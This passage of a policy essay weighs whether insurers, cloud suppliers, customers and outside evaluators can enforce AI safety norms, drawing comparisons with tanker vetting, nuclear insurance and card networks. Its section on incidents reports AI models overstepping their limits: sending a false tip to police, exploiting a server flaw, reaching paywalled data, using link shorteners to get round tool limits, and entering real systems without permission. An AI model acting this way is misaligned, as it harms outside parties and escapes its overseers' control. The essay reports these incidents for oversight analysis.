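NEIL has the strongest position of the four, although federal rules let reactor owners use another private insurer or prove they have equivalent protection. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, so a second specialist insurer would struggle to spread its risk.

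Buyers of tanker services are much less concentrated. Over 100 companies belong to OCIMF, and commodity traders hire tankers too. A shipowner who fails one company's vetting can try another, but has fewer alternatives than there are companies, because the next company can read the same inspection report. Oil companies also vet ships that other firms have hired if those ships will carry their cargo or call at their terminals.

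Visa and Mastercard dominate card payments through contracts. No law requires a shop to accept cards, but a shop that stops will lose customers who expect to use them. The US Justice Department alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that Visa's network handled more than 60 per cent of American debit transactions. Merchants can't escape the networks' security rules by dropping one network for the other, because both apply the same standard.

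The number of counterparties matters partly because a small group can more easily apply the same norm. A larger group can also do this by using shared records and common standards, as the many oil companies do. Even with only two dominant insurers, a careless firm could choose the more lenient one if their standards differed.

The law helped create two of these bottlenecks by making insurance compulsory for tankers and reactors, but governments did not choose who would sell it. The number of sellers stayed small because the possible losses were so large that an insurer needed much of the market to bear them. Compulsory insurance doesn't always have this effect, since most countries require drivers to have liability cover and many still have plenty of competing car insurers. Oil companies in the tanker industry and networks in the card industry became hard to avoid because they controlled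 access to revenue.

### Who buys from AI developers

Anthropic sold 47 per cent of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, up from 32 per cent in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2023, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which summarises a Reuters report on Anthropic's IPO filing. The share was 48 per cent in the first half of 2026 with Microsoft included, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

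These figures measure sales made through the clouds, presumably mostly to other companies. A bank that already uses Amazon's cloud, for instance, can buy Anthropic's models there and pay Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The fees came to about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, or $351 million. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue, a practice OpenAI has criticised as inflating Anthropic's sales. Subtracting the fees would reduce the clouds' share of 2025 revenue only slightly, to about 43 per cent.

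If Amazon stopped selling Anthropic's models, the bank could buy them from Anthropic directly or through another cloud. Changing suppliers would take some effort, and some customers might switch to a different model on Amazon instead. But Anthropic could win back some of the business, so it would lose less than the clouds' 48 per cent share if they refused to sell its models.

The customers themselves are less concentrated. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that the two largest each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but that in 2026 no customer has accounted for more than 10 per cent and the five largest have together provided about 25 per cent. According to 程, some investors have guessed that the two largest in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that also offer rival models.

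A customer that provided a tenth of Anthropic's revenue could insist on safety conditions, but most customers have far less influence. By spring 2026, more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Anthropic's models, according to Asianet Newsable. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the first half of the year, $1 million is about 0.003% of its annual revenue.

Most large customers can leave at short notice, which gives Anthropic reason to keep them happy, but customers who leave over price or reliability put no pressure on it to follow a safety norm. If the five largest customers all made the same demand, they would have roughly $4 billion of half-yearly revenue to bargain with. They could share evaluations of a model but decide separately whether to buy it, as oil companies do with tanker inspections. An agreement to boycott a developer would be more likely to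 draw scrutiny from competition authorities.

Individual consumers have even less influence. Subscriptions brought Anthropic $789 million in 2025, about 17 per cent of its revenue, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026). They matter more to OpenAI, whose revenue comes mainly from consumers, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Millions of OpenAI's subscribers would have to leave over the same issue to have much effect. Card networks and app stores handle many subscription payments and could, in theory, act on consumers' behalf, but they would need a safety norm to enforce.

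OpenAI has disclosed less about its customers than Anthropic has, so it is harder to tell how much the company depends on any one of them. Its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year this summer, Fortune (2026) reported, compared with over $47 billion for Anthropic in May, though the two companies may calculate these figures differently. A contract worth $400 million a year would therefore be about 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

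### Insurers and governments

An AI developer can go without liability insurance much more easily than a tanker owner can. No convention requires it to carry a certificate, and losing its modest cover would hurt it mainly by putting off large customers who require it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. It could offer some of those customers a guarantee backed by its own money, an option that a company with one ship and a mortgage doesn't have.

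The clubs' history suggests that a legal requirement for very large cover could make it harder for AI developers to avoid insurers. There are only a few frontier developers, and an insurer would need most of them as customers to spread even part of a catastrophic loss. But the developers might all suffer similar accidents for similar reasons, so insuring more of them might spread the risk less than insuring more ships does. The Commission's estimate of the minimum scale for shipping therefore can't be applied to AI.

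Governments can refuse to buy from a developer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has shown, but a developer with many private customers can survive that. They can also use legal powers that no other customer has. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic could not avoid that order by finding another buyer. The order is evidence of what public regulation can do, but we can learn little from it about governments' leverage as customers.

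### Cloud companies with four roles

A developer can survive losing a customer, but it can't train or run its models without computers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed in an amended filing to paying Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver computing capacity. Anthropic also conceded that moving its work to other clouds would take a lot of time and money and could make its computing less efficient.

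Anthropic has some protection against losing a supplier. It uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to LatestLY, and buys computing power from several companies. But if a major supplier cut it off, the others might not have enough spare capacity to replace the lost computing power. Chip designers have less direct power over Anthropic, because much of their hardware is in data centres owned by cloud companies. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a cloud company that served a particular developer, but that would also punish Nvidia's own customer.

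Amazon and Google therefore come closest to the position that the P and I clubs or NEIL occupy in their industries. They also invest in Anthropic, distribute its models and compete with it, which gives them conflicting reasons to act.

As suppliers, they would lose money by refusing Anthropic. Amazon would risk a contract worth at least $110 billion. This makes F very large in the inequality for the counterparty's decision.

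As investors, Amazon and Google lose if an accident makes Anthropic less valuable, but they are also likely to gain if it grows quickly. Amazon is due to own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 per cent after the share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, so they could not replace Anthropic's directors to enforce a norm. Google has some influence through its funding terms, since it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), but those targets reward growth. A similar contract could make funding depend on safety if the investor wanted it to.

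As distributors, the cloud companies know a lot about Anthropic's business. They can reportedly see its prices and contract terms, and at the end of 2025 they were collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that its customers owed. This information helps them estimate how much damage a refusal would do, but is much less useful for judging whether a model is safe. The filing warns that they could use what they know when deciding how much computing power to give Anthropic and how actively to sell its models.

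When a supplier competes with its customer, its motives for enforcing safety norms are hard to judge. If Google refused to supply Anthropic after a failed safety test, customers might move to Google's Gemini models. Anthropic could then argue that Google had used safety as an excuse to harm a rival, and competition authorities are already watching these relationships. Google could respond by applying the same test to Gemini, but enforcement would then cost it more. Visa doesn't have this problem when it penalises a shop, because it doesn't run shops.

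Outsiders could just as reasonably suspect a cloud provider of ignoring a safety problem to protect its investment and its largest customer. They would need to see the evidence behind a decision to tell whether the provider had been too harsh or too lenient.

A cloud company can also voice concerns without refusing to do business. Schwartz, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the Trump administration acted against Anthropic. A supplier's warning may prompt officials to intervene even when the supplier would lose too much by intervening itself.

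Microsoft has had a similar mix of roles with OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's.

Other developers depend less on outside suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its models in its own data centres, and Meta has large data centres too. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has enough computing power to sell some to Anthropic. If Amazon and Microsoft agreed on a strict safety norm, they could put great pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI but very little on Google. They would have even less control over a model that anyone can download, because if they refused to host it, its users could run it on their own computers or find another cloud.

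## Compliance that an outsider can check

A counterparty that could refuse a firm's business still has to find out whether the firm follows the norm. Oil companies face this problem with thousands of tankers they neither own nor operate. Their main tool is the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), a shared database that OCIMF opened in 1993.

### One tanker inspection

An operator that wants to carry an oil company's cargo needs a recent SIRE report on its ship, because many charter contracts contain vetting clauses. The programme is voluntary, and OCIMF relies on its members to submit reports. The operator asks a member oil company for an inspection, and the company sends its own inspector or hires an accredited one. The company often bills the operator for the visit, but the inspector works for the company.

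SIRE 2.0 replaced the original inspection system on September 2, 2024, according to West P&I. Before the visit, the operator answers questions about the ship's equipment and recent history, and software now uses those answers to compile a questionnaire for each ship. Some questions are asked at every inspection, while others depend on the type of ship or change from one visit to the next, which makes it harder for a crew to rehearse. A false answer could cause the software to leave out questions that would reveal a problem, and OCIMF holds the operator solely responsible for accuracy.

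The inspector usually boards while the ship is loading or unloading and works through the questionnaire on a tablet. The questions cover equipment, procedures and what OCIMF calls human factors. For example, an inspector might check that a gas detector works, that the ship has a sound procedure for calibrating it, and that an officer can show how to use it. The last check matters because human error precedes almost all maritime incidents, as OCIMF's chairman wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* (2023).

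The inspector records where the ship or crew fell short. Under OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Conditions of Participation, Policies and Procedures* (2023), the operator can comment on the draft and again on the final version, for example to explain that it has since replaced a faulty valve. The report then goes into the database without a pass or fail grade.

As *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* points out, a tanker neither passes nor fails an inspection. Each oil company reads the report alongside the owner's profile, the ship's history and the findings of government port inspectors, and decides for itself whether to use the ship. Two companies could disagree about the same worn mooring rope because one is sending the ship to a sheltered terminal and the other to an exposed one. A common pass mark could also look like an agreement among competing buyers to boycott certain ships. OCIMF has filed guidelines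 for the programme with the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, and must follow them.

### What sharing saves and what a one-day visit misses

OCIMF lists a price of £45 per tanker report for its members and £55 for other eligible buyers, such as terminal operators and oil traders, while government safety bodies pay nothing. Sending an inspector costs far more than buying a report.

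Figures published beside the same price list cover a twelve-month period in which the database held about 22,500 reports on 8,000 vessels, or nearly three inspections per vessel. Users opened about 8,000 reports a month, so each report was opened about four times on average over the year. If every reader had needed a separate inspection, each vessel would have had about twelve that year. The database probably avoided fewer inspections than this implies, because some users opened the same report twice or would have gone without an inspection.

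Sharing inspection reports lowers the cost of monitoring and makes a company more likely to learn of a fault that another company's inspector found. It also leaves many companies dependent on one inspector, and if that inspector overlooks a cracked pipe, every reader of the report will miss it too. Even with sharing, tankers may be inspected too often, since the oil companies' inspections are in addition to those the law requires.

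An inspector typically has about a day on board, and the crew knows the date, so they can tidy the ship and put its paperwork in order beforehand. An officer who correctly explains how to enter an empty cargo tank may still skip a step at sea when the crew is tired and behind schedule. Inspectors also can't reach some parts of the ship. They can't look for rust inside a tank full of oil, for example. According to BIMCO (2020), a shipping association, OCIMF temporarily allowed inspections without an inspector on board during the pandemic and left the choice to the company submitting the report.

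In December 1999 the tanker Erika, whose hull was badly corroded, broke in two off Brittany. A classification society, a private body that checks ships against technical standards, had certified it, and the oil company Total had vetted it. French courts later convicted both over the pollution, Total because it had vetted the ship carelessly.

### Ship surveyors, nuclear peers and card auditors

Classification societies examine a ship's hull and machinery every year, and much more thoroughly every five years, often in dry dock. Their surveyors can therefore reach places that a SIRE inspector can't. But the shipowner chooses and pays the society, and can move to another. P and I clubs require their members' ships to keep their classification certificates. They also order their own condition surveys, typically when an older ship applies to join. The club picks the surveyor and can make cover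 conditional on repairs.

These surveys work best for a ship's physical condition, which changes slowly, as with a rusted plate. They work less well for the crew's behavior, because a crew that behaves well during a visit may not do so the next day.

The US nuclear industry makes more effort to observe conduct. Insurers' engineers visit plants to check things such as fire protection. Separately, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded after Three Mile Island, sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other plants, spends about two weeks watching operators at work and in simulated emergencies. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak freely. People who live near a plant can't see its grade, but the utilities' chief executives learn each other's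 grades, and the insurer NEIL considers them when setting premiums.

Card networks oversee millions of merchants and can't watch them this closely. Large merchants usually hire an approved assessor for a yearly audit, while most smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. Many must also have an approved company scan their internet connections for weaknesses every three months.

The retailer Target passed its audit in September 2013. By November 12, thieves had entered its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, according to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate committee staff. They installed malicious software on Target's tills and took about 40 million card numbers. Target's security software raised alarms as early as November 30, but its staff didn't act in time. An auditor in September could confirm that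 Target had security software, but not that staff would respond to its alarms two months later.

In 2009 Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief risk officer, defended the standard by saying that investigators had yet to find a breached company that was compliant at the time of the breach. That may have been true, since a company can fall out of compliance the day after an audit. But a certificate gives little assurance if investigators can determine only after a breach whether the company was compliant.

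| Check | Who chooses the observer | What the observer mainly sees | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRE inspection | Oil company | Ship, procedures and crew on one day | Nearly three a year per vessel |
| Classification survey | Shipowner | Hull and machinery | Yearly, with a full survey every five years |
| Condition survey | P and I club | Physical condition | When the club wants one |
| INPO evaluation | INPO | Operators at work | About every two years |
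| Card-security audit | Merchant | Systems and records | Yearly |

Who chooses the observer probably matters more than who pays the bill. A tanker operator may pay for a SIRE visit, but it can't hire a more lenient inspector directly. (It can choose which oil company to ask, which gives it some influence.)

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories polluted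 less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

### What AI buyers can test

A bank considering an AI model can test it before signing a contract. It can give the model a thousand old customer enquiries, count the mistakes, and try to trick it into revealing account details. It can repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the bank can examine it without asking permission.

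The bank can't see how the developer trained the model, how the developer's staff use it, or how well it is protected from theft. It may not even know that a more capable model exists until the developer announces it. These matters have little effect on whether a customer-service system gives correct answers, but a large effect on whether a developer might cause a catastrophe. A stolen model could help criminals who never signed a contract, and a developer's staff may give an unreleased model access to important computer systems months before customers can buy it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, argued in a January 2025 post in its *Updates* that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

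Safety compliance is harder for an AI customer to check than for a tanker charterer. The charterer can inspect the ship that might sink, but the AI customer can inspect only the product, and some of the worst accidents could begin inside the developer.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

AIUC-1 gives buyers something like a card-security certificate for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. It comes from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents that meet the standard. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) describes a consortium of more than 100 corporate security chiefs behind it, with technical contributors from Cisco, Stanford and Anthropic, among others. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists its six areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability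 and society, but cautions that the standard is one small company's commercial initiative.

Certification begins with choosing which product or agent to assess, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC then helps the applicant fix any gaps and tests the agent. AIUC looks for invented answers, leaked data, harmful output and unsafe use of other software. It also tests whether an attacker can take control of the agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls.

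AIUC writes the standard, coaches applicants and runs the technical tests. Schellman only assesses applicants, which separates the final decision from the coaching, but it relies partly on AIUC's test results. Applicants also hire their own auditors, as merchants do.

AIUC-1 audits are annual, with new tests every quarter. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly testing is closer to continuous observation than a yearly payment card audit is, but testers can still miss what an agent does between tests.

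The standard also changes every quarter. The January 2026 revision introduced controls for agents that speak and merged two requirements, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Aguardic counted 51 requirements in March. On April 15 another revision updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, with more attention to agents' identities and the outside tools they use, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. Frequent revisions help the standard keep up with new kinds of attack, but certificates from different quarters may not mean quite the same thing. The revisions also make it harder to collect the years of comparable results that an insurer would want.

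A wiki entry titled *AIUC-1* describes the standard's society section as covering catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. An auditor might establish that a shopping assistant will not help a user make a weapon, but the same model could behave differently in another company's product, where the safeguards may be weaker. Zeltser notes that the certificate applies to the agent and not to the management system around it, which a separate standard, ISO 42001, covers. A frontier developer could train a dangerous new model without affecting its customers' certificates.

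### What developers have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They face civil penalties if they fail to follow their own frameworks, but they largely decide what the frameworks require. A customer can therefore compare a developer's conduct with its promises, but not with a detailed common standard.

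The developers must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Insurers and customers do not automatically receive these summaries or reports, which contain some of the information they would find most useful. In the documents they publish, developers may leave out trade secrets and details that could endanger security.

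The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Under the code, developers of the most capable models write a safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries only if doing so is needed to deal with the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

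Some developers publish more than this. Anthropic issues a report with each new model and a broader risk report every three to six months. But developers write these reports themselves, and a counterparty needs someone else to check them.

### Outside evaluators, and who sets the terms

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's staff could read the models' unedited chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The companies decided which confidential evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report, according to METR's statements reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

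METR has used such access to disagree publicly with a developer. It reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version, an internal review, and details of a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the level of risk. One objection was that the survey's sample size and questions made it weak evidence.

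The terms were tighter for a review of another section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, but did neither. Even an unused veto reduces what readers can infer, because they would not normally hear about a review that a developer blocked.

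Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

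Redactions can still remove most of what a reader would want to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. An insurer that reads the assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgement, much as NEIL has to trust INPO's when it uses an INPO grade.

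Some critics doubt that METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR publicly criticised the February report, which suggests that it does not merely approve what Anthropic writes. It is also growing, since in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million over six months. But neither point answers the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

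A larger evaluator could have different conflicts of interest. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, and Anthropic would help fund its own evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

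In each of these arrangements, the developer agrees to the evaluation and negotiates its terms. Under SIRE, by contrast, the buyer commissions the inspection, and the operator accepts it because it wants the charter. To share evaluations in the same way, Anthropic's largest customers would have to commission them and make contracts depend on the results. They would also need tests that different evaluators could repeat in order to compare developers. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said such tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

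### Incidents that the developer found late

An outsider with full access to a developer's staff still could not learn from them what they do not know. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form and falsely indicated that it might know something about a case.

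Anthropic discovered the fake tip on September 28, more than ten weeks after its model sent it to the Philadelphia police, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that they hadn't known about the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam. It had been in their records since July, but nobody had reason to look for it.

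The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic described on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on one of its tools. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and switched off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new safeguards worked.

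Most of the cases came from an ongoing review of old transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs was affected. An insurer could learn from the report what kinds of things go wrong, but could not work out how often they happen.

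An earlier investigation shows how difficult the search can be. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later reported that the scan had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as severe.

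These delays make it riskier for insurers to rely on customers' applications. If an insurer had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had ever broken into outside systems, the company could presumably have answered no in good faith. Cancelling a policy over a false answer deters lying, but it can't make a developer report something it hasn't discovered. Legal reporting deadlines that run from the date of discovery have the same weakness. A false police tip would probably fall outside California's definition of a serious incident, which centres on deaths, injuries and dangerous losses of control.

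AI developers have an advantage over shipowners because an AI agent's actions can be recorded in full as text, while a tanker's crew may leave little trace of a skipped safety step. Anthropic could reconstruct an incident from January because it had kept the transcripts. A counterparty with the right to have someone search such records would see conduct over many months, which a one-day visit cannot show. But the search would be expensive, and the developer would have to open some of its most confidential files.

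### No agreed measure of catastrophic risk

Before an insurer can reward a precaution with a lower premium, it has to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk. Fire insurers can work this out from past claims, but reactor meltdowns are too rare for that, so nuclear engineers break an accident down into steps. They estimate, for instance, how often a plant might lose outside power and how often its backup generators fail to start, using records of similar equipment. They can then calculate how much another generator would reduce the chance of damage to the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The estimates are uncertain, but utilities, insurers and the regulator can debate the same figure.

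Frontier AI has no agreed measure of this kind, though developers can test how often a model misbehaves in a particular situation. After the break-ins, Anthropic recreated parts of them in a simulation. In one version, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

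Nobody could convert a fall from 80 to 30 per cent into a change in the probability of catastrophe, because that would require knowing how often models meet such situations, what other safeguards would stop them, and which dangerous situations nobody has thought to test. Anthropic's tests before release had given it no sign of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems, and it expects other gaps remain. Experts with excellent access can also disagree about what they see. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

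Shipping has gaps in its data as well. OCIMF's chairman admitted in 2023 that the industry did not consistently collect information on safety incidents. But tankers run aground and collide often enough for insurers to learn from claims, whereas no AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe that insurers could use to estimate the value of a precaution.

Counterparties could still enforce particular practices. An insurer might require a developer to disconnect its security tests from the internet, let an independent evaluator search the transcripts, and tell anyone affected by an incident about it within a week. An outsider could check all three, so d would be high in the earlier inequalities, but the insurer would have little idea of Δp, the reduction in the chance of an accident. It could reasonably expect fewer break-ins, but would be guessing if it offered a discount on cover against a catastrophe.

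## Counterparties that share in the losses

Nuclear insurers, like AI insurers, have had few large accidents to learn from. But every US reactor operator has money at stake in the safety of the others, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them all pay after a severe accident. The Act provides compensation in layers, and each layer pays only when the one before it runs out. NRC gave these figures in July 2025:

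| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Every reactor operator | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge of up to 5 per cent | The same operators | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

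The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion.

The operator of a single-reactor site pays an average of $1.1 million a year for the private insurance. That premium would match expected claims if each site had one full $500 million loss about every 450 years. The second layer costs operators very little until one of them has an accident, when every operator, including those at other firms, owes a payment called a retrospective premium.

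Taxpayers originally carried much of this risk. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of the private cover. Congress began replacing that promise in 1975 with retrospective premiums, which started at $5 million per reactor.

No accident has yet required money from the second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the last of it in 2003. They also advanced living expenses to families who had left the area.

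### What one operator owes for another's accident

If an accident did $10 billion of harm to the public, private insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners of 95 reactors would owe the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. A utility with one reactor would owe $100 million even if that reactor were hundreds of miles from the accident, and a company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion. If the harm reached $16.3 billion, these bills would reach their maximums of about $166 million and $3.3 billion. The law lets operators pay over several years, at no more than about $25 million per reactor per year before the surcharge.

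The operator that caused the accident owes the same $100 million per reactor as every other operator, so if it has only one reactor, it pays about 1 per cent of the harm it did to the public. That payment alone would be a weak deterrent, but the operator also loses its plant. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance.

The other operators have a clear reason to want the accident prevented, but the retrospective premium alone doesn't make prevention worth much to any one of them. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of causing a $10 billion accident. A utility with one reactor then faces an expected bill of about $94,000 a year for accidents at the other 94. Halving the risk would save it $47,000 a year, which would not pay for one experienced engineer. All the operators together would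 save about $4.5 million a year, far less than it costs to run INPO, the industry's peer-evaluation body, which employs several hundred people.

Operators probably worry less about the retrospective premium than about an accident elsewhere closing their own plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany quickly shut eight of its reactors, and by May 2012 Japan had none running. If a large American reactor stood idle for a year, its operator might lose around $300 million in electricity sales, nearly twice the maximum retrospective premium. But closures depend on politics, while the premium is a legal debt that each operator can calculate in advance.

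### The operators' mutual and INPO

The Price-Anderson layers compensate the public, while NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, covers damage to the plants. According to the credit rating agency AM Best (2024), NEIL tries to keep enough money to pay for two losses at the full limit of its policies.

If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member a retrospective premium of ten times its annual premium, so a member that normally pays $3 million a year would owe another $30 million. NEIL has never used this power. It could first suspend its distributions to members, so a utility might lose money because of another member's accident even if NEIL never charged it a retrospective premium.

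Sharing losses works only if members can pay their part. NEIL therefore requires each member to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. This keeps out firms that couldn't pay what they owed the other members, and it makes members' promises to each other more believable.

NEIL also has staff and contract engineers who help members prevent losses. It relies partly on INPO to assess how operators behave, and INPO has said that utilities must be INPO members to get NEIL's cover. If so, a utility that left INPO would have to replace its property insurance.

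NEIL uses INPO's grades to set premiums, which saves it the expense of sending its own teams to watch control rooms for two weeks at a time. INPO can't fine anyone, but a bad grade means a higher premium. The utilities' chief executives also have a reason to press a colleague whose plant has a bad grade, since their companies own the insurer that would pay for any damage there.

### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

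Critics of the Price-Anderson Act object that operators keep the profits from nuclear power without bearing its worst losses. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for Fukushima's victims at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. The American layers of coverage would pay less than a quarter of that. Victims would bear the rest unless Congress stepped in. Operators pay no premium for the protection the liability cap gives them.

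Congress capped liability to encourage investment. It also wanted to ensure that the public would have money after an accident, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the cap was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed probability of accidents that have never happened in the United States.

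Even a small subsidy could make utilities less careful, but abolishing the cap might do little to reverse that. A typical utility would go bankrupt long before it had paid $70 billion, so unlimited liability would add little to what it could already lose. The cap probably matters more for the largest companies, which have more assets to protect.

Loss sharing may weaken an operator's incentive to avoid accidents more than the cap does. In the $10 billion example, the cap has no effect, but the operator that caused the accident still pays only about 1 per cent of the harm. Price-Anderson removes much of the pressure that liability would put on a careless operator, but gives the other operators a reason to apply pressure themselves. The critics would have a much stronger case if operators did not monitor each other.

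### Shipping clubs, oil companies and card networks

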